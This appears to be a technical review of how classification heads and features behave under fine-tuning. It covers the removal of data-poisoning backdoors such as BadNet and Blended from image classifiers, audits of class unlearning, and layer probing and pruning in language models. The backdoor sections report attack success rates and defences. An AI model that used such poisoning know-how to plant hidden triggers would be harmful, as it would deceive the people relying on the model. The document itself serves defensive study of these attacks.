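| BadNet | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 3.2% | 16.7% |
| Blended | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% | 8.5% | 61.2% |
| SSBA | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% | 5.6% | 21.0% |
| Label-consistent | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% | 65.0% | 89.9% |
| Average attack success | 90% | 91% | 74% | 15% | 53% |
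| Average clean accuracy | 94.7% | 94.4% | 92.6% | 91.8% | 93.6% |

Training only the existing head had almost no effect on the backdoor. Freezing a new random head and training the features removed most of it, but lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points. With 5 per cent of the images poisoned, this method reduced attack success to between 4 and 36 per cent on the four attacks, with clean accuracy between 91 and 92 per cent. Training the new head along with the features left attack success at 20 to 61 per cent and clean accuracy at 93 to 94 per cent.

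### Why the features have to move

Min and colleagues plotted the features of networks with the Blended backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 10 per cent, images with the trigger formed a cluster separate from the clean images of the attacker's class. At 1 per cent, the two groups were mixed.

Suppose the attacker's class is "gull". If a duck with the trigger has the same feature vector as a real gull, any new head will give them the same output. If their features are separate, a head can classify them differently, but the clean images contain no triggers, so training on them does not directly teach the head to do this. The plots therefore explain the failure at low rates better than the success at high ones.

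A new random head that stays frozen forces the features to move towards its rows, as in the networks that Hoffer and colleagues trained under a fixed head. Freezing the old head does not have this effect, because that head already classifies clean images well and the features receive little training signal. Min and colleagues found in initial experiments that the features changed too little. If the new head is trained too, it can adapt to the old features instead, which would explain why the fourth method preserved more accuracy but removed less of the backdoor.

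### Feature shift tuning

Min and colleagues' own method, feature shift tuning, also starts with a random head and trains all layers, but it penalises the new head for resembling the old one:

$$\min_{\theta,W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}\big(W h_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big) + \alpha\,\langle W, W_{\text{old}}\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert W\rVert = \lVert W_{\text{old}}\rVert .$$

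The inner product $\langle W, W_{\text{old}}\rangle$ multiplies the matching entries of the two heads and adds up the results. Suppose the old head has a single row, $(3, 4)$. The inner product is 25 for an identical new row, 0 for the perpendicular row $(4,-3)$, and $-25$ for the opposite row $(-3,-4)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the setting for CIFAR-10, these products add 5, 0 and $-5$ to the loss. Training could otherwise keep lowering the loss by making the opposite row longer, so the method rescales the head to its old length after every step.

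The penalty affects the features indirectly, by pushing the head away from its old position so that the classification loss moves the features towards the head's new position. Because this head can still adjust to the clean images, the model loses less accuracy than it would with a frozen random head.

The features could in principle change without removing the backdoor. If $R$ is a rotation, then $(WR^{\top})(Rh) = Wh$, so rotating the head and all the features together leaves every output unchanged, including those for images with the trigger. A changed head therefore doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone, and we have to measure attack success to find out.

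Across 19 combinations of attack and low poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, the method reduced average attack success from 87.8 to 0.5 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1 to 93.1 per cent. At poisoning rates of 10 to 30 per cent, attack success was at most 3.3 per cent and clean accuracy was between 90 and 93 per cent. The method needed 10 epochs, compared with 100 for the two simpler methods with a new head, and still worked with only 50 clean images. Against an attack designed to keep the features of poisoned and clean images mixed, it reduced attack success from 83.0 to 1.4 per cent.

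On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, attack success averaged 44 per cent with a frozen new head, 67 per cent with a trainable one and 0.4 per cent with feature shift tuning. Under the two simpler methods, the success rate rose again as training continued, so the networks seem to have gradually recovered the backdoor.

Feature shift tuning had a much smaller advantage with a pretrained transformer on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It reduced attack success to 0.2 per cent, while training a new head together with all the other layers reduced it to 1.9 per cent. Clean accuracy fell from 85.2 per cent to about 80 per cent with both methods, and to 71.5 per cent with a frozen new head.

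VGG19 ends in several fully connected layers, and a penalty that pushed only the last one away from its old weights did not remove the backdoor. Applying the penalty to all of these layers reduced attack success to 6.2 per cent on average. The layer just below the last can evidently hold enough of the backdoor that changing the last layer alone does not remove it.

### Forgetting a class by changing one number

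Class unlearning aims to make a trained network unable to recognise one or more classes while preserving its accuracy on the others. A privacy request or faulty training data may make this necessary. The standard reference is retraining from random weights without the class, but this takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed many approximations that need less. The usual tests measure accuracy on the forgotten class, which should be near zero, accuracy on the retained classes, and the time needed.

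Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, passed these tests by changing only the bias $b_c$ of the class to forget. They subtracted a constant $\beta$ from it, which lowers the class's score by $\beta$ for every image.

For example, suppose a network knows ducks, gulls and geese, and we subtract 10 from the duck bias:

| Photograph | Scores before (duck, gull, goose) | Scores after | Answer before and after |
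|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 8, 3, 1 | −2, 3, 1 | Duck, then gull |
| Clear gull | 2, 7, 1 | −8, 7, 1 | Gull both times |
| Unclear gull | 5, 4, 0 | −5, 4, 0 | Duck, then gull |

The network no longer recognises ducks, and its accuracy on gulls has improved because it can't mistake a gull for a duck any more. But all the feature vectors are the same as before, and adding 10 back to the bias restores every original answer.

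The same pattern held on real data. In a ResNet-18, subtracting 15 from one bias reduced accuracy on a CIFAR-10 class from 93.2 per cent to zero, while accuracy on the other nine rose from 95.5 to 96.1 per cent. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, accuracy on the forgotten class also fell to zero, with no loss on the others. Zheng and colleagues present this as a diagnosis of weak tests, not as a privacy method. Anyone who can inspect the head can see which class has an unusually low bias.

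Ordinary training also lowers a class's bias when no training image belongs to that class. The scores of absent classes fell for the same reason in the fine-tuned networks of Mai and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues propose two methods to keep the biases of forgotten classes from becoming extreme. But a network with normal biases could still have forgotten a class in the head alone, because changing the row $w_c$ can have the same effect as lowering the bias.

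### What a new head finds after unlearning

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's features still contain information about a forgotten class. They froze networks after unlearning and trained a linear probe on the features of labelled images from all classes, including the forgotten one. They also assigned each image to the class with the nearest mean feature vector. The table gives average accuracy on the forgotten class for a ResNet-18 made to forget one CIFAR-10 class.

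| Network | Its own head | Linear probe | Nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Never trained on the class | 0% | 77.4% | 47.1% |
| Random-label (trains on wrong labels) | 0% | 92.5% | 80.3% |
| SalUn (changes only the most relevant weights) | 0% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| UNSIR (disrupts the class with noise, then repairs the rest) | 0.5% | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| SCRUB (moves away from the original predictions) | 0% | 74.8% | 55.3% |
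| NegGrad+ (increases the loss on the class) | 0% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| SVD (projects out the features of the class) | 0% | 61.8% | 34.5% |

After Random-label and SalUn, a new head recognised the forgotten class almost as well as the original network had. But a probe also reached 77.4 per cent on a network that had never trained on the class (second row). Such a network can learn features for beaks and feathers from gulls, and the probe, which is trained on labelled ducks, can use them to recognise ducks. Only accuracy above this 77.4 per cent baseline suggests that a network still contains something it learned from the forgotten images. The probe gives no such evidence for SCRUB, NegGrad+ or SVD on this task.

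The baseline, the probe's score on a network that had never trained on the forgotten classes, varied greatly between tasks. With one forgotten CIFAR-100 class, it was 85.2 per cent, higher than the score on the original network or any of the unlearned ones. With 20 forgotten Tiny ImageNet classes, it was only 30.4 per cent, while the probe scored between 55 and 64 per cent after unlearning with the six methods in the table. The evidence that features survived unlearning is therefore much stronger for Tiny ImageNet.

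Gao and colleagues explain the near-zero accuracy of the original heads with neural collapse. After unlearning, the rows for the retained classes still pointed towards their class means, but the row for the forgotten class did not. They also prove that if the features have fully collapsed and stay fixed, the forgotten class's row in the best head for the NegGrad objective points directly away from that class's mean. The other rows shift slightly towards that mean.

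The methods were applied to the head alone to test whether changing it was enough. When the task was to forget one CIFAR-10 class, every method reduced accuracy on that class to 0.01 per cent or less and kept accuracy on the other classes between 93 and 95 per cent. The features were still exactly those of the original network, so the usual tests can't distinguish successful removal from no change below the head.

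### An audit without images

A probe trained on labelled ducks can learn the class from those images, so its success is ambiguous. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tried to recover a forgotten class without any images of it. Their audit needs only the unlearned network and the name of the class. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Draw random feature vectors from a normal distribution and classify them with the network's head, until each of the nine retained classes has 500,000.
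2. For each retained class, keep the 500 vectors that the head classifies with the highest confidence, with their predicted label.
3. Also keep the 500 with the lowest confidence, but label them as the forgotten class.
4. Train the head on all these vectors, with the feature extractor frozen.

Dehghani and colleagues tested ten unlearning methods on three types of network. The results here are for ResNet-18, averaged over ten forgotten classes per dataset. Before the audit, average accuracy on the forgotten class was between 0 and 13 per cent. The first three columns of figures show accuracy after the audit. The last column shows accuracy after an earlier test, the Prototypical Relearning Attack, which uses five real images of the forgotten class to restore that class's row in the head.

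| Unlearning method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet, five real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the class | 32.7% | 46.7% | 39.4% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 32.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% | 47.6% |
| Negative Gradient | 56.8% | 64.9% | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 23.1% | 69.3% | 30.6% | 37.0% |
| Random Label | 71.6% | 81.9% | 49.6% | 59.2% |
| Boundary Shrink | 70.5% | 82.0% | 24.8% | 48.2% |
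| Learn to Unlearn | 58.9% | 77.7% | 38.0% | 54.2% |
| SCRUB | 33.2% | 75.0% | 35.8% | 59.2% |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2% | 97.1% | 44.2% | 86.2% |
| SalUn | 80.9% | 35.7% | 22.8% | 57.8% |
| DELETE | 95.2% | 61.4% | 33.8% | 48.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the audit restored almost full accuracy after Bad Teacher and DELETE (2025). After fine-tuning and SCRUB, it recovered no more accuracy than it did from a network that had never trained on the class. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy exceeded that baseline only after Random Label and Bad Teacher, but with five real images it exceeded the baseline by more than 30 points after every method. A low audit result is therefore weak evidence that the class is gone from the features.

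The recovery also cost some accuracy on retained classes, between about 1 and 5 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 8 on the other datasets. To take this into account, Dehghani and colleagues combine the gain on the forgotten class, $R_f$, with one minus the loss on the retained classes, $R_r$:

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{2R_rR_f}{R_r+R_f}.$$

For DELETE on CIFAR-10, the average gain was 0.95 and the average loss 0.04, which gives a score of about 0.96. The difference is this score minus the score of a baseline network that never trained on the same class. The main results use the largest difference over all the classes tested, which makes recovery look stronger than the averages do. For example, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 has a largest difference of 0.18, although average recovery was slightly below the baseline.

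It is not obvious why random vectors should help to recognise ducks. Dehghani and colleagues show that one training step on the relabelled vectors raises the average duck score relative to another class $j$ if

$$\langle \mu_{\text{synthetic}},\, \mu_{\text{duck}}\rangle + r_j > 0,$$

where the two $\mu$ are the mean relabelled vector and the mean feature vector of real ducks, and $r_j$ is a correction that they expect to be small. For Bad Teacher on CIFAR-10, however, the inner product was slightly negative for all ten classes, while the recovery scores were between 0.79 and 0.98. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so this does not contradict the proof, but the inner product does not explain the success of the audit.

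Their confidence measurements suggest a simpler explanation, that the audit teaches the head to assign uncertain cases to the forgotten class. After Bad Teacher, the network's average confidence in its answers was 26 per cent for real images of the forgotten class, compared with 96 per cent for correctly classified images of other classes. If most of the uncertain test images are ducks, assigning uncertain cases to the duck class works well even without any specific information about ducks. This could also explain the recovery in networks that had never trained on the class.

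This would also make several forgotten classes harder to recover, since uncertainty alone doesn't distinguish them from one another. When networks had to forget five CIFAR-100 classes, the audit recovered nothing after SCRUB or DELETE, although five real images per class restored 39 per cent accuracy after DELETE. The audit restored 45 per cent accuracy after fine-tuning and 52 per cent after SalUn, so the forgotten classes remained distinguishable in some networks.

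Deleting the forgotten class's row from the head offers little protection. When Dehghani and colleagues replaced the row with random weights before the audit, accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class still reached 95.1 per cent after DELETE, compared with 94.9 per cent when they left the row in place. They used a held-out validation set to choose the best version of each retrained head. If this set contained real images, the procedure as a whole used some real data.

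### Changing the features instead

One response is to prevent forgetting that happens only in the head. Gao and colleagues replaced each row of the head with the mean feature vector of its class and updated these means during unlearning. The duck row then moves with the ducks' features, so the network can forget ducks only if those features change.

Forgetting became harder, and on CIFAR-10 the networks' own heads still recognised the forgotten class 13 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the unlearning method. A new linear probe reached 31.2 per cent after UNSIR but 85.7 after Random-label, compared with a baseline of 77.4. Gao and colleagues describe the probe results as consistently below the baseline, but only the UNSIR results are below it in all six settings. With UNSIR, accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 classes was 91.8 per cent, about 2 points below the original.

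A result below the baseline means that the features are less useful for ducks than those of a network that never trained on ducks. Unlearning has then removed the influence of the duck images and also damaged features that training on the other classes would have produced anyway. This may help if the aim is to make the class hard to relearn, but satisfying a privacy request does not require it.

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, instead remove the direction of the forgotten class from the features. If $w_u$ is that class's row in the head, they replace each feature vector $h$ with $Ph$, where

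$$P = I - \frac{w_u w_u^{\top}}{\lVert w_u\rVert^2}.$$

In an example with three fully collapsed classes, ducks are at $(1, 0)$, gulls at $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and geese at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Removing the duck direction sets the first coordinate to zero, which moves ducks to $(0, 0)$, gulls to $(0, 0.87)$ and geese to $(0, -0.87)$. The retained classes stay as far apart as before, and without biases, a duck gets the same score for every class. Le and colleagues prove that when there are more classes, the retained ones also stay at equal angles to one another.

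If the projection is only an extra step after the extractor, however, it is equivalent to changing the head, because $W(Ph) = (WP)h$. Anyone with access to the layers below it can train a new head on the original features. A second version of the method therefore trains the extractor itself, using only images of the forgotten class, to produce the projected features:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{forgotten class}} \big\lVert h_\theta(x) - P\,h_{\text{old}}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

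Even if this worked perfectly, a new head could recover the class in the three-class example. Let $v$ be the second feature, and let the new scores be $3v$ for gulls, $-3v$ for geese and a constant 1 for ducks. A duck, with $v=0$, scores 1 for duck and 0 for the others. A gull scores 2.6 for gull and 1 for duck, and the head classifies a goose correctly in the same way. The projection has moved the ducks to a point that no other class occupies, so a head with biases can still pick them out.

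Le and colleagues measure forgetting in the features by how similar they are to the features of the original network, or of a network retrained without the class. This measure can show that the features have changed, but not whether a new head could still recognise the class. A linear head would fail to recover the class only if the features of forgotten images overlapped with those of the retained classes.

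## Whether the pattern holds in language models

A language model's head has one row for each token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary, instead of one for each class. Qwen3-8B's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *The Benchmark Illusion*). Given a text, the model scores every token as a possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that actually followed.

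### From classes to next tokens

Next-token prediction is still classification with cross-entropy, but its classes are tokens, which are not categories people want to sort texts into. "A duck swims across the" and "A frog sits beside the" can both continue with "pond". The head needs similar features for the two sentences to predict that word, while a task that sorts texts by animal needs different ones. The question for a late block is therefore whether its output is specific to next-token prediction.

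Every block of a transformer adds its result to its input. If $x^{(\ell)}$ is the vector that enters block $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is what the block computes, the vector after $L$ blocks is

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} f_\ell\big(x^{(\ell)}\big).$$

The head of a language model works on the sum of the input embedding and every block's output, so an early block's contribution can reach the head even if no later block uses it. Later blocks can still cancel that contribution or outweigh it with larger ones. Unlike in the image ResNets, the vectors keep the same number of dimensions throughout, so the skip connections can carry the input unchanged from the first block to the last.

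### Resetting the top blocks of BERT

An early test of whether late blocks help with new tasks used BERT-Large, an older 24-block model trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) replaced the head as usual, but also gave new random weights to the top one to six blocks and to the pooler, a small layer between the last block and the head. They then trained the whole network, using validation data to choose how many blocks to reset.

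They used eight language tasks. Four of the datasets had between 2,500 and 8,600 training examples, and in further tests they cut all eight datasets to 1,000 examples each. The table gives means and standard deviations over 20 runs for four of the twelve combinations. The scores are accuracies in per cent, except for the grammar task, where they are correlations multiplied by 100.

| Task and training examples | No reset, 3 epochs | Top reset, 3 epochs | No reset, longer | Top reset, longer |
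|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (2,500) | 69.5 ± 2.5 | 72.6 ± 1.6 | 72.3 ± 1.9 | 73.1 ± 1.3 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (1,000) | 78.6 ± 2.0 | 81.9 ± 0.5 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 82.1 ± 0.3 |
| Follows, contradicts or neither? (1,000) | 52.2 ± 4.2 | 66.4 ± 0.6 | 67.5 ± 1.1 | 68.8 ± 0.5 |
| Is the sentence grammatical? (8,600) | 63.0 ± 1.5 | 63.9 ± 1.9 | 62.4 ± 1.7 | 61.9 ± 2.3 |

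With three epochs of training, resetting the top blocks raised the mean score on every dataset and usually reduced the variation between runs. The largest gain was 14 points, but training longer without a reset gained 15 points on the same task. On most tasks, longer training left a difference of about a point or less between models with and without the reset, so the original top blocks mainly slowed fine-tuning.

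Besides the reset, fixing the optimiser also made runs more stable. The version of the Adam optimiser commonly used for BERT left out a correction for the first steps, which made the tenth step about 6.5 times too large at Adam's standard settings. On the smallest dataset, 48 per cent of runs without the correction performed about as well as guessing. Zhang, Wu and colleagues restored the correction before they tested resets, so it does not account for the gains in the table.

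BERT's top blocks may be overspecialised to its original training task. Results for other models of the time fit this explanation less well. With the reset, the average score of RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer, rose from 78.2 to 83.5 per cent on the smallest dataset. Its standard deviation fell from 12.1 to 1.4 points, so the reset probably helped mostly by preventing failed runs. ELECTRA and BART gained little or nothing.

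Tamkin and colleagues also reset single layers of the smaller, twelve-layer BERT before fine-tuning. This had little effect on their three tasks, except when they reset the first layer before the grammar task. They suggest that other layers held the same information, or that the two neighbouring layers helped the reset layer learn a useful solution. If either explanation is right, a layer can be easy to replace without being specific to the original task.

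### Which depth gives the best features

More recent studies freeze the language model and compare how well each layer's outputs work as features. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) did this for Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers trained to predict the next token; Mamba, which processes text recurrently; and BERT. The 32 tasks included classifying texts, grouping them by topic, ranking search results and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the final one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

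The margin is somewhat inflated, because the best of several dozen layers will often beat the last one by chance. A consistent pattern over 32 tasks is harder to explain by chance.

Skean and colleagues connect the result to how strongly each layer compresses a text. They take the vectors of all its tokens, measure the share $p_i$ of their total strength along each main direction, and compute the entropy

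$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i .$$

The entropy is 0.69 for two equally strong directions and 0.06 when their shares are 0.99 and 0.01. In Pythia, it dips sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues found the same dip, and the best accuracy at intermediate layers, in AIM, an image transformer that predicts patches of a picture in sequence. Four image transformers with other training objectives improved up to the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that predicting the next item causes the pattern, whether the items are words or patches. BERT fits this explanation poorly, since it has no strong dip but its intermediate layers still outperform its final one.

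Results from newer models complicate the link further. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two models trained to produce text features. On classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, scores rose through the early layers, stagnated or fell at around 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, and then recovered. They usually peaked in the last few layers, though not consistently in the final one. The weaker middle layers coincided with the low-entropy layers that Skean and colleagues had associated with the best features.

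Other results also point to the later part of the network. In *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026), which builds sentence features from values inside the attention step, the strongest layers were 20 to 27 of 32 in LLaMA-2 7B and between 26 and 31 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. *ReverseEOL* (2026) obtains sentence features by prompting, without further training. It reports that in three models of about 7 billion weights, the last layer was consistently worse than the best layer, and the second-to-last was the best or close to it.

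The answer also depends on where in a block one takes the features. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* compares eight points inside every block. For language models, it recommends the output of the second normalisation step at 60 per cent of the depth. On average, this fixed choice recovered 86 per cent of the gain from searching all layers and points. If the final output gave an accuracy of 70 per cent and the best point 75, recovering 86 per cent of the gain would give 74.3. The recommendation is based on the same comparison, so the recovery may be lower on new tasks. The recommended depth is also at the edge of the region where Rizwan and colleagues found weak features, and it is unclear whether the models, the tasks or the point within the block explain the difference.

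Training a model to produce good features can make its final layer the best source of them. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) compares models trained for searching page images. Jina-embeddings-v4 did best at its final layer, by more than 2.5 points. In Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, layer 20 of 28 and the final layer were effectively the same, scoring 80.16 and 80.10. These models differ in more than their training objective, but their results show that the last layer is not always a poor source of features.

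Thennal D K and Fischer (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders*, cut the late layers off four language models and then trained what remained for 1,000 steps to place texts of similar meaning close together. Removing up to 30 per cent of the layers hardly affected performance, and removing up to 80 per cent reduced it only modestly. Most of the late layers were therefore unnecessary for this new task, though they may still be needed for the model's original abilities.

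### Removing late blocks

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed consecutive blocks from Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi-2 models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. If we delete the block before block $\ell$, block $\ell$ receives $x^{(\ell-1)}$ instead of $x^{(\ell)}$. This does little damage if the two vectors are nearly the same. To find the best $n$ blocks to remove, they therefore looked for the smallest angle between the vectors before and after:

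$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{\langle x^{(\ell)},\,x^{(\ell+n)}\rangle}{\lVert x^{(\ell)}\rVert\,\lVert x^{(\ell+n)}\rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. It was usually smallest among the deeper blocks, but it was large whenever the last block was included, so that block had to stay. After blocks were removed, a short round of further training repaired the mismatch between the blocks on either side of the gap.

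As blocks were removed, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed nearly level and then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. This happened once 45 to 55 per cent of the blocks were removed in Llama-2, about 35 per cent in Mistral, 25 in Phi-2 and 20 in Qwen. But the loss on next-token prediction grew steadily with every block removed, even after repair.

In Llama-2-70B, removing any blocks lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. MMLU accuracy, however, held up even when the model had to write out its reasoning, so long answers alone do not explain the drops in accuracy. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper blocks matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge.

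Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the removals on later models and tried harder to repair the shortened models, training them on answers written by the originals. With a quarter of its blocks removed, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90 per cent of its performance on a group of multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tasks that require a written answer. The multiple-choice group includes HellaSwag, so its average may hide a larger loss on that test.

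Training all the remaining weights on GSM8K problems did not restore the original scores either. Llama rose from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 before the removal. Qwen 2.5 rose from 2.1 to 65.2, compared with 89.4, and Mistral reached only 11.3, compared with 46.1.

They also removed one block at a time. Removing some early blocks in Qwen or some deeper ones in Llama made little difference, but removing blocks near the middle of Llama made it fail at sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, even when it had to produce only the first token of the answer. Without block 23, Qwen wrote code with many unbalanced brackets, though its summaries of news articles mostly stayed good. Mathematics and code therefore depend on more than the late blocks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that performance on GSM8K depends strongly on both middle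 and deep layers, while removing shallow layers does the sharpest damage to knowledge and retrieval.

Multiple-choice tests can also overstate how much a model retains after parts of it are deleted. Wen and colleagues deleted half of Qwen3-8B's individual weights, rather than whole blocks, and asked the same questions in two formats, one of them multiple choice. Of the questions that the original model answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model could answer 39 per cent in Swahili and 12 per cent in English only as multiple choice. For these questions, the first token of the right answer had typically dropped to third or fourth in the model's ranking of next tokens. A list of four options can hide this drop, so stable MMLU scores after blocks are removed are weak evidence that nothing important has changed.

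### Redundant blocks and specific blocks

Removing a block, like resetting one, only measures how much the rest of the network depends on it, so it doesn't show whether a removable late block is specific to next-token prediction. Suppose "pond" needs a lead of 1 over "road" to be the model's answer, and two late blocks each add 2 to that lead. Removing either block leaves the answer unchanged because the other still adds enough, even though both blocks only predict the next token.

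There is some evidence for this kind of redundancy. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports, based on interventions on running models, that layers in the second half do not build further on intermediate results from earlier layers. Their contributions may be closer to separate terms in a sum, which a model can lose one at a time. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that models identify the possible answers to a multiple-choice question in the first half of their layers and choose one in the second half. Yet Llama-2-70B kept its MMLU accuracy without a large share of its late layers, so layers other than those that normally choose the answer may also be able to do so.

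The finding from image classifiers that holds best in language models is that the final features are often not the best ones for other tasks. The evidence that a layer is specific to the training task is strongest for the last block, because next-token prediction needs it but its output often gives weaker features than an earlier layer's. The depth of the best layer carries over less well. The tunnel in image classifiers compresses features towards the end, whereas many language models compress them in the middle and then expand them again, and their best layer can be anywhere from the middle to the end.

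These comparisons measure features and the damage from removal. None of them involves retraining different layers to correct a misleading correlation. The text results for last-layer retraining came from BERT with few classes. Rizwan and colleagues come closest to the question by testing whether shared wording misleads a model about meaning. For example, "The duck chased the goose" means the same as "The goose fled from the duck", but shares more of its wording with "The goose chased the duck". A layer passes if it places the two sentences with the same meaning closer to each other than either is to the third.

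Layers at every depth made errors on this test, but the upper ones made fewer. Further training to follow instructions helped mainly in the upper half. The two models trained to produce text features were almost perfect when only a name differed, but still struggled when the sentences differed in an attribute, such as a colour, or in who did what to whom. Choosing a later layer therefore reduced the effect of this misleading cue but did not eliminate it.
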